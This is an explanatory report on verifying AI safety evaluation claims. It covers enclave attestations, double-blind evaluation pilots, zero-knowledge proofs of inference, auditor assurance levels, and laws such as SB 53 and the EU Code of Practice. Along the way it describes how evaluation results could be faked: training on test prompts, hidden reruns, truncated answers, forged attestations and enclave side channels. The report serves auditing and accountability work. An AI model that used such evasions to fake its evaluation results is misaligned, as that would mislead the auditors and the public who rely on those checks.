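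Here too, rounding differences mean that two computers running the same training rarely produce exactly the same weights, so the verifier has to accept a near match. Other researchers soon used this tolerance to construct false training histories that passed the check and took less computation than real training. Deterministic training would remove the need for a tolerance, but it is harder to achieve when the work is spread over thousands of chips.

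Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud extended the idea in 2023 to proof-of-training-data, a way to check whether a model came from the dataset its developer declares. The developer commits in advance to the random seed that determines the order of the data, so it can't choose a convenient order afterwards. A model briefly does better on text it has just seen, so the verifier tests whether each checkpoint shows this improvement on the data that supposedly came right before it. If it doesn't, the record is probably false. The method caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. The experiments used GPT-2 and other language models with up to about a billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has.

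The verifier needs the checkpoints, code and data, so a developer would have to give a trusted auditor access to some of its most valuable secrets. The check is also better at finding large omissions than small ones, and could easily miss a few hundred undeclared documents among billions. That limit is serious for the invented refusal test, because its 2,000 prompts and their ideal answers would make up a tiny part of the training data. If the developer trained on them in a short, unrecorded stage, an auditor could search the declared dataset and find nothing.

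## Can a confidential evaluation be proved to have run as reported?

An auditor who fails to find 2,000 test prompts in a model's training data still can't be sure that the developer never trained on them. Keeping the prompts from the developer is safer. But developers of closed models won't hand over the weights either, so the two sides need a place to run the test where neither can see the other's secrets. Readers, who see neither the prompts nor the weights, then need evidence that the reported score came from that test. A secure enclave can provide both the place and the evidence, if people trust the company that made the chip. A zero-knowledge proof provides the evidence through mathematics, but requires much more computation.

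### How a hardware attestation works

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the method behind the enclave tests that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key that encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. If the machine's owner inspects that memory, they will find only scrambled data.

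During start-up, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the evaluation program. These hashes are the enclave's measurement. The chip signs a report containing them, which is the hardware attestation. Before sending any secrets to the enclave, an auditor would do the following:

1. Send a random number and check that the attestation includes it, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new.
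2. Check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.
3. Compare the measurement with the one she expects for software she trusts.
4. Encrypt her data with a key that the attestation also contains, so that only this enclave can read it.

The weights and prompts arrive after the enclave has started, so the measurement doesn't cover them. The evaluation program has to hash them itself and add the hashes to the report. For the invented test in which a model refused 94% of 2,000 harmful prompts, the attestation might contain:

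```
measurement:   5d2a...  (operating system, harness-v2)
random number: 60f3...  (chosen by the auditor)
report data:   checkpoint-7   c04d...
               prompts-v3     91af...
               run record     7b1e...
               result         1,880 refusals out of 2,000
signature:     chip's private key
```

A reader can't interpret the measurement 5d2a... without knowing which software produces it. If the source code is public and the build is reproducible, she can compile the software herself, get the same file and compare the hashes. She can also leave this to others, since one honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution. Without a reproducible build or a public copy of the program, she learns only that "something with this digest is running" (Imamura 2026, *Attestable Audit*), and that program could print 94% regardless of what the model answered.

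Someone also needs to inspect the source code. If the operating system allows remote logins, for example, an administrator could change the evaluation program after the chip has signed the measurement. Some of the lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, are closed-source, so everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer about them.

Developers may want to keep some of their software secret too. Imamura suggests compiling it inside an enclave that runs an open-source build program. The enclave's attestation links the hash of the secret source code to the hash of the finished program. A second enclave inspects the same source code and signs its findings. A reader can match the hashes and learn, say, that a security scanner found no problems in the program now running, without seeing any of the code. The prototype scans only Python scripts, but Imamura sketches a version for closed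 weights, in which the enclave would run a safety benchmark and sign the score together with the weights' hash.

An attestation covers one run, so a developer can still run an evaluation many times and report only the best result. Imamura recommends that whoever relies on the result specify the test in advance, but the developer could still repeat that test until it got a good result unless the enclave also publicly registered each run before it started.

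### Attestable Audits

Researchers at the University of Cambridge have built a working version for language models. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, divide the process into three stages, each in a fresh enclave:

1. **Prepare.** The developer sends in the encrypted weights. The enclave compresses them if necessary and signs the hashes of both versions.
2. **Audit.** The developer sends in the model, and the auditor sends in the test code and prompts. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and publishes the score with an attestation.
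3. **Use.** The enclave loads the model for customers and shuts down if its hash doesn't match the audited one. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the weights and the audit score.

The last stage could let a customer verify that the audited model wrote her answer, even if she never receives the weights. Hashes alone can't do this for models behind an API. However, the developer would have to serve every such answer from an enclave, so the running cost matters.

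Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, in a CPU-only Amazon enclave. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (conversations that may provoke toxic answers). They compared the enclave with CPUs outside the enclave, once with the same number of cores and once at the same hourly price, and with a GPU running the uncompressed model.

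| | Enclave | Same cores | Same hourly price | GPU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper's introduction and conclusion put the cost of the enclave at 21.7 times that of a GPU. Its own table shows that this figure compares ordinary processors with the GPU:

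```
enclave / ordinary processors = 5.80 / 2.61 ≈ 2.2
ordinary processors / GPU     = 2.61 / 0.12 ≈ 21.7
enclave / GPU                 = 5.80 / 0.12 ≈ 48
```

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because it had no GPU of its own. A single test would still be cheap. If the answers to the 2,000 invented prompts averaged 250 tokens, the test would cost about $29 in the enclave and 60 cents on the GPU. The delay would be more of a nuisance, because the enclave would take about three days and the GPU 41 minutes.

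Judging by the scores, the enclave doesn't appear to have distorted the results. With 500 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so the three runs of the compressed model are consistent with one another. The toxicity rates are also too close to tell apart. One of them, 1.7%, would be eight and a half answers out of 500, so that run presumably had a different total.

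The compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the full model did on the GPU, though the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could audit the compressed copy and release the full model, using the preparation certificate to show that the audit is a valid approximation. But the certificate shows only that the copy was made from the full model, not that the two behave alike.

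The published protocol also has a gap. According to the paper's main text, the attestation ties the score to the model and the test, but in the step-by-step listing, the enclave signs the hashes of the model and the test and publishes the score separately. If the software followed the listing exactly, whoever passed on the results could change a score from 91% to 94% and the attestation would still be valid. Including the score in the signed data, as Imamura's design does, would fix this.

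Only the overall score leaves the enclave. For the invented test, readers would have good evidence of the 94% score, but nobody could examine the 120 answers that weren't refusals. The enclave could instead encrypt the full run record for the auditor and sign its hash, which would let the auditor inspect those answers while keeping the prompts secret from everyone else.

### The double-blind pilots

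In 2024 Anthropic and UK AISI tried out a confidential evaluation with PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined. They ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes this as useful practice that protected no real secrets.

The first tests in which both sides kept secrets came two years later. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside organisations had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. First, AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons had held these prompts in reserve and never shown them to any model.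 They covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts to test for content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The procedure has these steps:

1. The developer and evaluator agree on the test, and one of them rents the enclave. The only special power this brings is the ability to switch it off.
2. Each side checks the enclave's attestation.
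3. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and test.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator uploads the prompts and the test code.
5. Each side reviews the other's code and approves the run.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they have agreed on.

Code review is awkward when the code is secret, so the designers let each side hide parts of its code while a program checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so an evaluator can be fairly confident that the hidden code won't leak her prompts.

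The AVERI test ran on a single Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU, both with enclave features. Unlike an auditor in the Cambridge design, AVERI could examine the model's answers. It decrypted them, and its staff graded them. The technical report and Google DeepMind's announcement describe the method but give no scores, so readers have no safety result to trace. The report also labels the benchmark "AIRR 1.0" in one place and its hazard categories "AIRR 1.4" in another, without explaining how the two are related.

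Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of the design. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source functions would have taken too much work, so AVERI went ahead knowing it couldn't inspect all of the code. The enclave's operating system has public source code, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because they include private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

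These shortcuts matter more because Google both ran the cloud and owned the model. The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud company and a chip manufacturer are unlikely to conspire against a customer. Here the cloud company was also the party AVERI wanted to keep its prompts from. Google is unlikely to have put this much effort into a pilot and then cheated in it, but a sceptical reader must trust Google more than the phrase "double-blind" suggests. Running the evaluation on another company's cloud would have made the evidence stronger.

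Neither document shows that the weights in the enclave were the ones behind the public Gemini service. The pilot didn't need to show this because its purpose was to stop test prompts from leaking into training, but a safety claim would need it. If Google had published the hash of the tested weights and also served the model from an enclave, customers could have compared that hash with the hash of the weights being served.

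The technical report puts the computing overhead at less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA post, not from the pilot. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports higher figures from a trial by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, which ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs. The enclave made ordinary use of the model 6.7% slower. It added 33.4% when the testers also recorded the model's internal activity, which some audits require.

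The difference exists because GPUs compute at nearly full speed in an enclave, but their encrypted link to the main processor is slow. Normally the software records a long sequence of GPU instructions once and replays it with one command per token. The tool for looking inside the model doesn't work during a replay, so the processor has to send hundreds of separate commands instead. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave and sells such services, but they published the slower figure as well as the more favorable one.

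The trial also shows that the size limit has moved quickly. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues noted that enclaves couldn't yet span several GPUs. The largest models may need many machines, and Trask and colleagues name running across them as their next step. They now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, is also working on the method under a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST announced the agreement in March in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

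### How enclaves fail

An attestation can be valid even when the evaluation behind it is not. The best public evidence on how this happens comes from WhatsApp, which uses enclaves to summarise users' private messages. Security auditors found 28 problems before the feature launched, eight of them high severity, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*. Meta fixed 16 fully and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed, justifying each in writing. The table shows how the main classes of weakness would apply to a safety test.

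| Weakness | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| The measurement omits some software or settings | Altered code runs behind a valid attestation |
| The chip's firmware is out of date | An attacker exploits a known flaw and the auditor doesn't notice |
| The auditor accepts an old attestation as new | She sends her prompts to an impostor |
| Secret data leaks through side effects such as timing | The developer learns the prompts, or the auditor learns about the weights |
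| Someone extracts the chip's signing key | He forges an attestation for a test that never ran |

Trail of Bits blames most of WhatsApp's problems on how Meta built the system, not on enclaves themselves. Careful engineering can fix such problems, but key extraction is harder to deal with. Imamura cites researchers who extracted signing keys from current chips using physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. A developer that runs its own data centre has that access. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral third party host the enclave, which was not the case in the Google pilot.

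Old attestations can also stop passing the check, because a manufacturer revokes a version of its firmware when it discovers that the version is insecure. The developer then has to repeat the test on an updated machine, so it needs to keep the exact weights, prompts and software. An entry in a transparency log could offer some reassurance by showing that the attestation existed before anyone published the flaw, but it couldn't rule out that the developer already knew about it.

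### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short fingerprint that works much like a hash. For each output, the developer produces a proof that the committed model gives that output for that prompt. Anyone with the proof can check it without seeing the weights.

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers, and there is a shortcut for checking a multiplication. Suppose the developer claims that X times W equals Y, where W has b columns. The checker picks a random number z and compares two totals, with i, j and k counting the rows and columns from zero:

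```
Σᵢⱼ z^(ib+j) Y[i,j]  =  Σₖ ( Σᵢ z^(ib) X[i,k] ) × ( Σⱼ z^j W[k,j] )
```

If even one entry of Y is wrong, the totals agree for only a few of the astronomically many possible values of z. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) applies this check to the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. One of the model's steps multiplies a 24 × 7,168 matrix by a 7,168 × 512 one. Doing this directly takes about 88 million multiplications, while the work needed for the check is proportional to the size of the two matrices, which together have about 3.8 million entries. The proof system runs the check while keeping the numbers hidden.

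Other operations in the model don't fit this pattern, so the prover looks up their results in a table and proves that each result came from it. The system also has to account for every intermediate value, which makes the proofs slow. Schnabl and colleagues rejected the approach for their audits because a 2024 method by South and colleagues for proving evaluation results was orders of magnitude slower than an enclave.

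Proofs have improved a lot since then. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove a 2,048-token pass through a model with 13 billion parameters (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves twice as many tokens through a model more than twice as large in 92.5 seconds, on newer hardware. Solberg reports that Anthropic's FlashProve system handles Llama 4 Maverick, the largest model in the table with a proof of the whole computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) goes up to 70 billion parameters by checking only a sample of layers, and its result at that size comes from a single run.

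| System | Parameters | What it proves | Reported speed |
|---|---:|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | A 2,048-token pass | 803 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | A 4,096-token sequence | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | 401 billion | The next token after a 1,024-token text | About 111 tokens of text per second |
| Wang's DeepSeek system | 671 billion | Separate components only | 204,138 seconds for one multiplication |

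Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token, so proving its computation takes much less work than its total size suggests. Wang designed a system for all of DeepSeek-V3 but timed only selected parts. Proving the multiplication described above took 57 hours on a desktop computer. About 95% of that time went on proofs about the weights, which the developer could reuse. The rest still took two and a half hours, for just one of the model's many multiplications.

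The cost of proof may already be acceptable for a safety test. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as producing the same tokens, which would be impractical for a public service. But a 4,096-token proof costs about 6.4 cents. For a model of this size, proving all 2,000 answers in the invented test would cost at most $128 and take about two days on one GPU, if each prompt and its answer together fit within 4,096 tokens.

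A bigger difficulty is that these systems prove whole-number arithmetic, while models normally run on decimals that each chip may round differently. Solberg therefore converts the model to whole numbers first. On ordinary text, the converted model's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. A refusal rate for the converted model applies only to that model, so a developer that serves the original would need to show that the two refuse alike.

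Each of Solberg's proofs also reveals a little about the weights, enough to expose a closed model after about 20,000 proofs, or ten runs of the invented test. The proofs therefore suit open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each of its proofs covers a single token. It can optionally check every token of a saved answer by a looser standard. It doesn't check how the model sampled its answer, and can't detect whether someone has cut an answer short. In a refusal test, an answer that begins with a warning and continues with instructions could therefore be cut to look like a refusal.

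Faster methods check less of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to all of a model's intermediate values in a Merkle tree, then reveals only those along a path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. Checking only a few values gives a weaker guarantee because it can miss a change elsewhere.

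Proving the model's answers is also only part of proving a score. If another model judges the answers, the developer has to prove the judge's work and the final count too. No proof can cover a human expert's judgement. Among the existing systems that Xia and colleagues describe, the one closest to proving a full score proves that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the operations it covers took 131 seconds per 512-token input. However, that score measures the model's training objective, which is simpler to determine than whether an answer counts as a refusal.

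### Tang's three steps

In August 2026 Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, combined several of these ideas in a short proposal, *safety cases we can check together 2*. Tang complains that outsiders can't confirm that the system described in a system card is the one they are using, or that the test transcripts are complete. The "Model 4.5" that a customer uses today may differ from the "Model 4.5" they use tomorrow.

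The first step is to include a hash of the weights in every released model's name and to run the model deterministically, so that anyone with the weights can replay its answers. At this stage, only the developer has the weights. Developers could easily publish the hash now, and it would reveal nothing about the weights. It would catch honest mistakes, such as a model card that describes the wrong checkpoint, but not a dishonest company, whose server could display one model's hash and run another. The hash would also have to cover the system prompt and filters.

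The second step is to run the system card's tests in an enclave that records complete transcripts, input hashes and an attestation. This looks feasible for automated tests. The Cambridge prototype ran safety benchmarks and the Pour Demain trial ran a very large model, although nobody has yet combined the two for a frontier system card. Approved auditors could read transcripts too dangerous to publish. An enclave is less useful for human red-teaming, or for an agent that browses the web, because the attestation covers only what happens inside the enclave. This step also needs a public register of runs.

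Tang's third step is the most original. The developer would place an exact copy of the released system in escrow and commit to publishing it later, perhaps once public models surpass it on every risk the developer tracks. Anyone could then hash the weights, compare the result with the model's name and replay the tests, which would reveal whether the developer had invented the 94%.

They might find out years too late to affect the release, so the main benefit would be deterrence. That depends on a trigger the developer can't postpone, and because "surpass on every risk" is open to dispute, someone independent would have to decide when it has been met. The escrow holder would also need to check the hash on the day of the deposit and then protect the deposit, which would be very attractive to thieves. Old software tends to stop working, as the study of scientific notebooks found, so the deposit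 should include the full software environment and a record of the chips. Even then, a replay on later hardware might not match exactly.

Until the weights become public, Tang suggests using zero-knowledge proofs. A developer would have to prove only a sample of the answers. As in the NoCherry protocol, a randomness beacon could choose the sample after the developer had committed to the full transcript. If 60 of the 2,000 answers were invented, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. The proofs work only if the whole-number version of the model answered the prompts, so the developer would have to plan for this before the test.

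## Why do developers rarely publish such chains, and what might change that?

Publishing a hash of a model's weights would take a developer almost no effort, and a harness such as Inspect already writes a run record. Developers still publish few hashes and fewer logs, so the main obstacles are probably commercial, legal and organisational. Researchers have measured some of these obstacles, but others, including several that sound convincing, have only been asserted.

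### What people in the field report

The people who decide what goes into a system card could best explain why they leave so much out. Evaluation Cards draws on interviews that Reuel and colleagues conducted between February and April 2026 with technical evaluators, engineers and policy staff, some of them from AI companies. The paper gives the number of interviews as 12 in some places and ten in others, and its list of participants has 12 entries. The interviewers asked about reading results, including what people were trying to decide, what information was usually missing and what frustrated them. Their guide had no questions about publishing results or why a developer might withhold a log.

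The participants' answers are better evidence of demand. Nearly all the technical evaluators and most of the policy participants raised reproducibility, and every policy participant raised who had reported a result. Policy staff have little time to piece together technical details, so many intended readers would never open a published chain unless it began with a plain summary. Reuel and colleagues recruited participants through their own networks, mostly in North America, so the group probably cares more about evaluation than most readers of system cards do.

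*Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration* comes closer to the developers' side. It is a first-hand account by a designer who worked on OpenMined's software and interviewed AI companies, nonprofits, policy advisers and academics between 2021 and 2023. Participants were keen on secure enclaves, but even when the technology worked, collaborations struggled with the burden of making decisions jointly, unclear rules and security guarantees that were hard to interpret. The account gives no data or number of participants, so it is best read as a practitioner's impression. The designers of Google DeepMind's double-blind pilots also considered legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs, which are small for ordinary use of a model.

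### Dangerous prompts, trade secrets and leaked tests

Some test material is dangerous to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, points out that in biology even the questions and answer keys may contain information that nobody should publish widely. This is plausible, though the paper doesn't measure how much a published test would help an attacker. The danger also justifies withholding only part of the chain. In the invented test of 2,000 harmful prompts, the developer could still publish the settings and the hashes of its files.

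Trade secrets are a broader worry, because a log can reveal hidden system prompts, internal tools and the abilities of unreleased models. Thieves have taken research from at least two frontier AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues suspect that other cases never became public. These thefts give developers good reason to guard weights and training methods, but little reason to hide settings such as temperature.

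Companies in other industries show outsiders valuable secrets under strict conditions. Before a merger, for example, a "clean team" may examine a rival's confidential files if its members agree to stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. An AI company could let auditors read logs on its premises or on monitored computers under similar terms.

The risk of leaking tests is the best-supported reason not to publish. OpenAI found that three leading models could recall problems or solutions from SWE-bench Verified, so publishing a test can spoil it. Brundage and colleagues recommend adding canary data, distinctive entries that help testers detect whether a model trained on the test. They also want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test items without the auditor's consent.

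A developer can also publish a hash of the prompt file now and release the prompts when it retires the test. This works for a maths test but works badly for prompts about pathogens, which stay dangerous after the test is retired.

### Legal exposure

A detailed record gives a court more to examine. If someone used a model to hurt people, the victims' lawyers would want a log showing that the developer had seen 120 answers in which the model didn't refuse. A precise claim is also easier to prove false than a vague one, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

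The same law exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable at the time. A log made before publication could be the best proof of good faith, so legal risk is also a reason to keep careful records. It is a weaker reason to publish them, since the company can produce them in court if needed.

Auditors face legal risks too. Brundage and colleagues worry that a company might sue over a critical report that hurt its share price, and that small auditing firms would therefore avoid the riskiest systems. Researchers may also fear losing their accounts for breaking a company's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who follow agreed practices, while ensuring that somebody remains liable for harm. Developers could promise now, without a new law, not to retaliate against good-faith testers.

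### Staff time, incompatible tools and release dates

Reuel and colleagues argue that new forms and checklists make evaluators repeat work they have already done for the system card, and that past schemes of this kind had little uptake. Their system therefore collects existing records automatically. It can rebuild its whole database in under 20 minutes on a server with four virtual processors, but that time covers only the conversion of records. Before publishing a log, someone would have to check it for dangerous or confidential text. That check probably takes far longer, but nobody in these studies timed it.

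Incompatible tools add work, because a developer with its own harness would need to write a converter. Converters already exist for three common harnesses, so this is probably the easiest barrier to remove.

Release dates are a harder obstacle. Apollo Research, for example, got access to Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release. Brundage and colleagues expect even a basic audit to take a few weeks and a more thorough one months, so a full audit of the final checkpoint would delay most launches. They suggest checking slow-changing matters such as company governance once or twice a year, and using automated monitoring for software that changes weekly.

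Publishing a log needn't delay a launch, because the harness writes the log during the test. If checking its text takes time, the developer could release the card first and the log a month later. That would be too late for readers to influence the launch, but they could still find mistakes like the misconfigured test and the mislabelled charts that OpenAI and Anthropic had to correct.

### Little reward for disclosure

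A developer that publishes 2,000 answers lets critics pick out the worst ones, while a rival that publishes only a percentage avoids that embarrassment. Developers' behaviour fits this explanation. The average score in Stanford's Transparency Index has fallen, and its researchers blame weak incentives. Reuel and colleagues' database has a field for a link to the test's preregistered plan and another where developers can volunteer whether a benchmark is still maintained, but both were empty for every benchmark. The database is new, so some developers may not have known about the fields, and none of these figures proves a motive.

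Rewarding developers for documentation can also backfire. Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high score for complete documentation as evidence that the tests themselves were good.

Customers and insurers could offer developers better rewards. Insurers might give cheaper cover to businesses that choose audited models, and governments could buy AI for hospitals or the military only from audited companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend both measures but acknowledge that they have limits. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, don't focus on selling to businesses or even on releasing products, so customers have little influence over them.

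### Access for auditors instead of publication

Auditors can examine confidential records and publish only their conclusions, which avoids several of these problems. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for such audits. At higher levels, auditors need more access and rely less on the company's word.

| Level | Duration | Main records and access | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
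| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off; some internal documents; written statements from the company | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; safety cases; records of decisions; staff interviews | Systems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
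| AAL-3 | Several years | Weights and training data; detailed logs with cryptographic provenance; continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs on all systems; hardware attestation; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

To check the invented refusal claim, an AAL-1 auditor could send the model her own harmful prompts, but she would have to rely largely on the developer's account of how it got 94%. At AAL-2 she could rerun a sample of the developer's tests and read some of the logs. Brundage and colleagues expect this level to catch cherry-picked results. She would also compare statistical fingerprints of the audited and released models, although it is hard to tell closely related versions apart this way.

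Hidden test runs remain hard to detect even at AAL-3. Auditors at that level track computing use to find large secret training runs, but sending 2,000 prompts to a model uses so little computing that a few extra attempts would probably go unnoticed. Only the description of AAL-4 lists such small hidden jobs among the things auditors can detect. Registering every run before it starts would address the best-of-ten problem with far fewer resources, at least for tests on systems where the auditor can enforce registration.

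In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if companies and governments invested heavily. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies.

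The public would see a summary of what the auditor examined, at which level, and what she concluded. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report. Brundage and colleagues want that report detailed enough for a second auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps. A few people could then trace the claim, and everyone else would have to trust them. This resembles the controlled tier in the NeurIPS proposal, except that the auditor examines the company as well as the claim.

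### Can auditors be independent, and are there enough of them?

In most industries the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor, who may be reluctant to risk losing a client. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop huge frauds, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the manufacturer had certified too much of its own work. They recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and AI companies, and keep consulting separate from auditing. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit.

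Some of these safeguards are hard to apply in such a small industry. Auditors in other industries often treat 10% or 15% of their annual fees as the safe limit for one client. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers and charged each the same would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven willing to hire it. Many people with the right expertise also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs.

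The proposal's contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which already test models for AI companies. Their experience makes the technical detail more credible, but their organisations would benefit from a larger market for audits. The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, which promotes auditing and works on standards for it. The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, including donations from employees of leading AI companies. These donations raise a question about AVERI's independence, though Brundage presented them as a sign that insiders want more accountability.

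Auditing capacity may be the more immediate problem. Brundage and colleagues describe the pool of technical experts as small, and an AAL-2 audit would take a team months. They suggest recruiting academics and letting specialist firms work under a lead auditor. They also propose an oversight body, like the US board that supervises financial auditors, that could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

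### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report, which can be part of a system card, summarizing its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

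The law requires documents but does not require their claims to be traceable, so a developer can comply without publishing or even mentioning a run record, a prompt file or a checkpoint's hash. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a material contribution to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A refusal rate for weapons prompts might fall under this definition, but one for hate speech would not.

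Its rule on redactions is more useful to someone tracing a claim. A developer may remove text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The duty to keep information covers only what the developer redacted from a published document, so the rule doesn't stop a developer from deleting a run record that was never part of the document.

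SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. In July 2025, a California State Assembly committee added annual audits starting in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left them out. Developers have to describe their approach to using outside assessors, which is a much weaker duty.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a single AAL-2 audit would cost at least that much, so the threat of a fine gives a large company little reason to pay for one. The protection for whistleblowers may matter more. If a safety employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, for example by publishing a figure it knew to be false, the company can't punish her for telling the Attorney General. She could report that a log was falsified even if its signature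 was valid.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose evidence while governments verify what they say. California was still working out how to implement its law when the paper appeared in November 2026. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the California law foundational but limited, and asks whether rules centred on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk at all. A federal law could also override California's. One candidate is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a July bill whose full name includes "Independent Evaluation".

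### The EU's rules and the White House accord

The EU relies more on regulators than on public reports, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes evaluation results and give it to the regulator on request. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026.

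The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act and comes closer to requiring traceable claims. For the most capable models, companies that sign it agree to send the regulator a report with their evaluation results, an account of how they ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Code asks them to publish at most a summary of this report. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and to keep model documentation for ten years.

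Five samples are a weak check. If an employee had altered 60 of the 2,000 verdicts in the invented test, five random samples would include at least one of them only about 14% of the time (1 − 0.97⁵). The regulator can ask for more, so under the Code it can trace a claim to some of the evidence, but only if it makes the effort.

The US government has relied on a voluntary accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the accord was launched on 29 September 2026 and that the vice president praised working with the industry instead of regulating it. In December the two sides set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX will hire outside auditors by 31 December,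 and that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January.

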